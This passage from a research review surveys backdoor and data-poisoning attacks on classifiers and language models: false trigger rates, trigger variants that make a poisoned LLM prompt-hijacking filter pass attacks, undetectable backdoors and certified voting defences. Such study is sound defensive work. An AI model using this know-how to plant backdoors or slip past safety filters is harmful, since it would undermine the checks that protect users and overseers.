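where x + S is the text x with the phrase inserted. The formula is the same as for the attack success rate, except that S replaces the trigger. The false triggered rate of a whole trigger is the average of FTR(S) over those of its parts that people would use in real life. In practice, they averaged over five parts chosen by hand. They ran this test on five sets of texts, three for sentiment and two for abusive language.

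| Texts | Success with the full sentence | Average false triggered rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 96.0% | 63.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.5% | 55.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.5% | 72.0% |
| Twitter posts | 99.98% | 88.0% |
| Jigsaw online comments | 99.5% | 99.2% |

These averages depend on which parts the researchers chose, since the three film-review phrases above ranged from 40% to 94%, but Yang, Lin and colleagues report similar averages from further tests with more parts.

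The false triggered rate also doesn't measure how often false activations happen in use, because it covers only text that contains the phrase. If one negative review in 1,000 contained such a phrase and the rate were 64%, the backdoor would mislabel about six negative reviews in 10,000. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal so small an effect, and the backdoored model's accuracy on film reviews was within 0.1 points of the clean model's. Yang, Lin and colleagues argue that users would soon expose the backdoor by accident. They might on a busy website, but that depends on how common the phrases are.

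### Near-variants of a trigger

A model may also respond to phrases that were never part of its trigger. Lelle tested this on the small language model that classifies prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The model generates a one-word answer, so the results may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered RFC documents that describe internet standards. Lelle put 42 phrases in front of the hijacking attempts and measured how often the model classified the attempts as harmless.

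| Phrase before the prompt | 20 poisoned examples | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger with changed case, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC references without a section number | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Section number alone | 0% | 3% | 5% |
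| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 poisoned examples, changing the trigger's case or spacing made no difference, and RFC references not seen in training worked nearly as well as the trigger. References to other standards, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", mostly failed even though they have the same form. Lelle concludes that the model learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number rather than to technical citations in general.

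Lelle writes that references to other authorities do not activate the backdoor. The table mostly supports this, but 17% of prompts with such a reference got through, compared with none in the unpoisoned model. That is a considerable false activation rate for a security filter.

The learned feature seems to broaden as the attack gets stronger. New RFC references with a section number worked about half as often as the exact trigger with 20 poisoned examples, and almost as often with 25. But each column comes from a single trained model, so chance in training may explain part of the change.

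Other models learned something else from the same trigger. A Llama model with about 1 billion weights learned to respond to the word "per", which its trainer did not intend. Phrases that began with a lower-case "per" worked 90% of the time, even with random words after it, and other phrases only 5% of the time. The model could therefore respond to anyone who starts a message with "per our agreement". A different trigger, made of common English words, produced a backdoor in the original model that tolerated some changes of wording but was sensitive to capital letters, so someone who knows only the trigger can't predict which variants will work.

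### When nobody applied a trigger

A poisoned classifier can favour the target label even when nothing in the input resembles the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme gave their backdoored face-recognition network clean photographs, sorted into three groups by how the trigger's usual position would overlap the face. The network gave the target label to 32% of the photographs with no overlap, which tended to have small faces, and to 3% and 6% of those in the other two groups. The original network, without the backdoor, never gave that label.

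The original network had recognised only 54% of the people in the difficult group, so the poisoning seems to have turned many uncertain predictions into the target label. The same happened with a network that estimates age. Even with the trigger completely covered, at least 40% of the photographs got the target label, "0–2 years". Some of these photographs may have shown real infants, since the success rate in that test includes the target class.

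Researchers can't detect this problem from the baseline rate, because that rate comes from a classifier trained without poisoned examples. They also need to test the poisoned classifier on inputs without the trigger and count how often it wrongly picks the target label. Otherwise they may credit the trigger with successes that would have occurred without it.

If the trigger is an everyday object, such as a pair of sunglasses, a visitor who wears it for ordinary reasons can set off the backdoor without meaning to. This is not strictly a false activation, because the full trigger is present. It happens more often when the object is more common. If 2% of visitors wore such sunglasses and the trigger worked on 99% of them, the system would mistake about one visitor in 50 for the target person. Gu and colleagues could rule out such accidents for handwritten digits because the corner with the trigger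 was dark in every ordinary image, but nobody can check every future photograph of a street in this way.

Other objects that resemble the trigger may also activate the backdoor. The first version of *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (Wenger et al., 2020) reported such false positives for most of its physical triggers. The later version leaves this result out of its main text, although the false positive rate matters as much as the success rate when judging a physical trigger.

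Ordinary image collections already contain many objects that can serve as triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searched collections such as ImageNet for objects that often appear beside the things a classifier is meant to recognise. When the researchers changed the labels of images containing these objects, the objects became triggers, and the resulting models behaved like ones trained on specially taken photographs. Nobody added anything to the pictures, so only the labels distinguish a trigger from the background.

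Models sometimes have backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. The paper describes natural backdoors as being as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker could exploit either. That is reasonable when someone sets out to fool the model, but a pattern found by a search program may never appear in an ordinary photograph. An object such as a tennis ball can appear in one, and if it changes the label as often in a model trained on clean data as in a poisoned model, poisoning is not the cause.

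## Whether success or failure can be guaranteed

Researchers have proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, some backdoor attacks must succeed and some defences must work. But most of these proofs cover simpler classifiers or more restricted attacks than the experiments in earlier sections.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

A guarantee can apply to every input or only to the average success rate, and an average can hide a class on which the trigger often fails. It can also apply to every training run or only to most of them. Attack B from the section on chance works on every input in half of the trained models and on none in the other half, so its success on every input is guaranteed only with a probability of 50%.

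It also matters what the attacker has to know. Earlier proofs that one poisoned example can be enough assumed an attacker who knew the whole training set, according to Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They set out to prove the same for an attacker who knows much less, and define success as

Pr [ f(T(x)) = t ] ≥ 1 − δ

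Here T(x) is the triggered input, t the target label and δ the permitted failure probability. Unlike the attack success rate, this probability includes inputs that already belong to the target class. The definition also requires the error on clean inputs to stay within a limit.

### A single poisoned example

Peinemann and colleagues begin with linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. They prove that one poisoned example can make such a classifier give the target label to every triggered input, with high probability. The proof has four premises:

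- The clean training inputs do not exceed a known size.
- Training minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a wide enough margin, plus a penalty on large weights.
- The classifier's scores always lie between −B and B on clean inputs.
- The attacker knows these limits, the number of training examples, the training method and the strength of the penalty, but does not need to know any individual example.

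The last step of the proof shows that if no clean input scores below −B and the trigger adds at least B, every triggered input scores zero or more and gets the target label. The limit on clean scores rules out cases like the one in the simplified classifier from earlier sections, where a trigger with a weight of 10 failed on an image that contributed −12.

Training a linear classifier in this way also removes one source of chance, because the penalised loss has a single best solution and every run that finds it produces the same classifier. The remaining uncertainty is whether the clean examples happen to work against the poisoned one, which is unlikely when the data have many dimensions.

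If the clean data are always zero in some direction and the attacker knows that direction, as with a pixel that is black in every image, the attack is guaranteed to succeed against a linear classifier that meets the other premises. The backdoored classifier also gives the same answers on clean data as one trained without the poisoned example, so testing on clean data can't reveal the backdoor.

The result for neural networks requires much stronger assumptions. The network must use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and have no biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's input. Its layers must be very wide, and its weights must stay close to their random starting values. Training must minimise the squared error in infinitely small steps. The attacker must also know how quickly the trained network's output can change near the poisoned example.

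Ordinary training breaks most of these premises. Typical image classifiers have biases, train in steps of a finite size, and often use the logarithmic loss described at the start. Their weights can move far from their starting values as the network learns features. The premise about the attacker's knowledge concerns the finished network, which does not exist yet when the attacker has to act. The theorem shows that the network will learn the poisoned example at some point in training, but the attack can succeed in use only if the network still gives the right output for that example when training stops.

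The attack can still succeed when a premise of the proof is broken, but the proof no longer guarantees it. In tests on two-class problems, including spam detection and telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, one poisoned example gave an average success rate of 100% over ten runs. By the reasoning used earlier, ten successes in a row on any one of these datasets would still be compatible with failure in up to 26% of runs.

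The triggers were not always realistic. On CIFAR-10, the change to each test image was about four times as large as the largest clean image, measured by the length of the vector of pixel values. A triggered image would therefore be at least about three times as large as any clean one, and an ordinary image file probably could not store it. The poisoned examples that the theorems require can also be far larger than clean data. Peinemann and colleagues do not establish whether a defender would notice these examples.

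Their work partly answers a question that Wang, Kundu and colleagues left open about what happens as the poisoned share of the data approaches zero. For the models the proof covers, an attack can succeed with a single poisoned example however large the training set is, but the theorem requires that example to be larger as the training set grows.

### From correctly labelled examples to new inputs

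The poisoned examples in a clean-label attack have correct labels, so a classifier can fit them perfectly while ignoring the trigger. A good fit to these examples therefore does not guarantee that the trigger will work.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove that success carries over from the training data to new triggered inputs under three conditions:

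- **The trigger misleads a clean network.** On triggered images of the target class, a network trained on clean data gives the correct label a probability of at most ε on average.
- **The triggers are similar across classes.** A number λ measures how much the triggers on other classes differ from those on the target class. It is 1 if every image has the same trigger.
- **The trigger works as a shortcut.** Poisoning changes the target label's score by nearly the same amount whether the network sees the trigger alone or on an image. The average difference is at most τ.

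The first condition rules out a classifier that ignores the trigger, because that classifier would get the poisoned training examples wrong. This condition also fits Turner and colleagues' finding that clean-label attacks work better when the poisoned images are harder to recognise. The third condition rules out a network that responds to a sticker only on speed-limit signs. Such a network would fit the training data, but the same sticker on a stop sign would not trigger the backdoor.

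When the conditions hold, the bound has the form

error on triggered inputs ≤ λ · O( (L + M)/α + further terms )

Here L is the average loss on the poisoned training set, M measures how flexible the network is, and α is the poisoned share of the target class. The remaining terms shrink as the training set grows, as ε and τ approach 0, and as λ approaches 1. The bound holds with high probability over the random draw of training data, whatever algorithm trained the network.

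The bound shows only that the error becomes small when everything in the brackets does. It does not give a success rate for a particular attack, because the O stands for an unspecified constant. As in the bound by Wang, Kundu and colleagues, a smaller poisoned share requires a lower training loss.

The guarantee also covers only the average error. The shortcut condition depends on the trained network, so nobody can confirm it before training. Two runs on the same data might both reach a low loss while only one satisfies the condition.

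Yu and colleagues bound the error on clean inputs without any of these conditions. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, that error is at most (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times the error on the poisoned training set, or about 4.2 times when α is 10%. So in a clean-label attack, the classifier's normal performance is easier to guarantee than the backdoor's success.

### When the attacker trains the model

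An attacker who trains the model can have much stronger guarantees. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it.

The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to every training procedure. It assumes, as much of cryptography does, that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A dishonest trainer can then plant a backdoor that works on any input for whoever holds a secret key. Nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone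 without the key make new ones.

That theorem guarantees that the backdoor is protected from someone who can only query the classifier. A second theorem extends the guarantee to someone who can read all the weights and the training data, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer whose features are chosen at random. It assumes that some mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

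Retraining a classifier does not necessarily remove a backdoor planted by its original trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training no longer changes its weights. They also prove that averaging a classifier's answers over randomly altered copies of an input limits the effect of small changes to that input. This defence does not protect against an attacker who can make larger changes than it allows for.

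None of these theorems shows that poisoned data alone can have the same effect. A dishonest trainer can build the hidden mechanism directly into the classifier or tamper with the random numbers used in training, but someone who only supplies data has to rely on the classifier learning the mechanism from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable.

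Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that some backdoors can't be planted by poisoning training data. Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs count as triggered. If the model learns this rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure is itself a practical method of learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples could use it too. An attack that relies on these labels to teach the model a rule is therefore guaranteed to fail if the rule is too hard for any practical method to learn.

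The argument assumes that the poisoned examples come from the same source as the inputs used to test the attack. It also assumes that the defender has full access to the model and a representative set of triggered inputs, which may be very hard to obtain. It therefore doesn't contradict the proof by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues that no method can detect every backdoor without any information about the attack.

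Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. In the easy version, the rule depended on the number at one secret position. In the hard version, it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The table shows how often the models and the defender correctly distinguished triggers from other lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

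| Rule | Backdoored models, training lists | Backdoored models, new lists | Defender, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models largely memorised the training lists but learned nothing that helped with new ones. One model still had an attack success rate of 30%, but this was not evidence of a working backdoor because it gave the attacker's response equally often to lists that were not triggers.

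### How voting can guarantee that an attack fails

A defender can have guarantees without knowing the trigger. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every input. Each training example belongs to only one part, so adding a poisoned example can change only one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on a road sign, 60 for "stop" and 40 for "speed limit". In the worst case, each added poisoned example switches one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two.

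| Votes turned | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | "Stop" |
| 9 | 51 | 49 | "Stop" |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Depends on the tie rule |
| 11 | 49 | 51 | "Speed limit" |

The usual tie rule picks the label that comes first in a fixed list. If that is "stop", the prediction is safe against 10 added examples, and if it is "speed limit", against only 9. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the general formula is

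certified number = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − e)/2 ⌋

where e is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two labels, the defender calculates this number for each rival label and takes the lowest.

Deleting an example also affects one vote. Altering an image can count as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to another. A certificate for 10 changes then covers only five altered images.

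The argument fails if one poisoned example can move other examples between parts, because that one example might then change many votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the general condition that the part an example belongs to must not depend on the value of any other example.

A certificate guarantees that poisoning has not changed the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting protects against backdoors only if the trigger doesn't already fool models trained without poisoned data. If a sticker hides so much of a stop sign that even these models vote for "speed limit", the certificate covers that wrong prediction.

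Researchers report certified accuracy, which *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which provably no poisoning within a given limit can change the prediction. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't bound the attack success rate, because the trigger may change the models' votes. To bound that rate, a defender would have to calculate the certificates on triggered images.

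Certificates for single inputs assume that the attacker can use the full permitted amount of poison against each input separately, although a real attacker has to use one poisoned dataset against all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) accounts for this with a collective certificate, a lower bound on the share of a test set for which the model's outputs stay correct.

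### What certificates cover and what they cost

Splitting the data into more parts means more votes can change without changing the result, but it gives each model less data to learn from. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) improved the voting by adding a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading labels. The table shows their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 16 networks trained on each part and combined into one vote.

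| Changes to the training data | 50 parts | 250 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 52.7% | 46.9% |
| Up to 20 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Up to 40 | none possible | 25.5% |

With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 25 changes. With 250 parts, a certificate can cover more changes, but each network is trained on only about 200 of the 50,000 images. Accuracy is much lower even for weak guarantees. With 50 parts and at most five changes, certified accuracy was 61.9%, while the full-size NasNet in earlier sections classified 93% of clean images correctly. Rezaei and colleagues note that certified accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy when few changes are permitted, so most of this loss probably comes from splitting the data.

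These numbers are small compared with how many changes many attacks make. The *Checkerboard* attack altered 20 CIFAR-10 images, which can count as 40 changes, and succeeded more than 95% of the time against an ordinary classifier. But an image without a certificate may still resist an attack, because the vote count assumes that one poisoned example can always change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic.

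In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model in an ensemble can withstand. With the CIFAR-10 training data split into 10 parts, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against up to 219 changed labels. With 1,000 parts, that number fell to 173. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data into more parts is therefore not always better, especially when the individual models are already robust.

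Those certificates are exact or nearly exact only for idealised networks of infinite width. They cover only changed labels and assume that the images are trustworthy. A backdoor attack adds a trigger to the images, so the certificates don't guarantee protection against it. The method's settings also trade some accuracy for robustness, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive.

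Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify robustness to backdoors specifically. They train each model on a random subset of the data and add random noise to both the training and the test images. Each subset probably contains only a few poisoned examples, and the noise weakens the trigger in those. They estimate the models' vote from a limited number of models, so the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

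On a two-class version of MNIST with only 1s and 7s, certified accuracy stayed above 45% when up to 2% of the training images were poisoned. An earlier method that used noise but no subsets could not certify anything useful when more than 0.5% were poisoned. This is progress, but a classifier that always answered "1" would be immune to poisoning and correct on about half of these images.

The guarantee also covers only clean-label attacks with faint triggers. The total change to each image, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, could be at most 1. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white reaches that limit.

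Noise lowers accuracy on clean images, and too much makes them impossible to classify. Training also takes a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

It is not known how much certified defences can improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that training models on separate parts of the data and having them vote is within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if each model learns from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is true, a better voting method could improve protection by only a constant factor, so larger improvements would have to come from models that need less training data.
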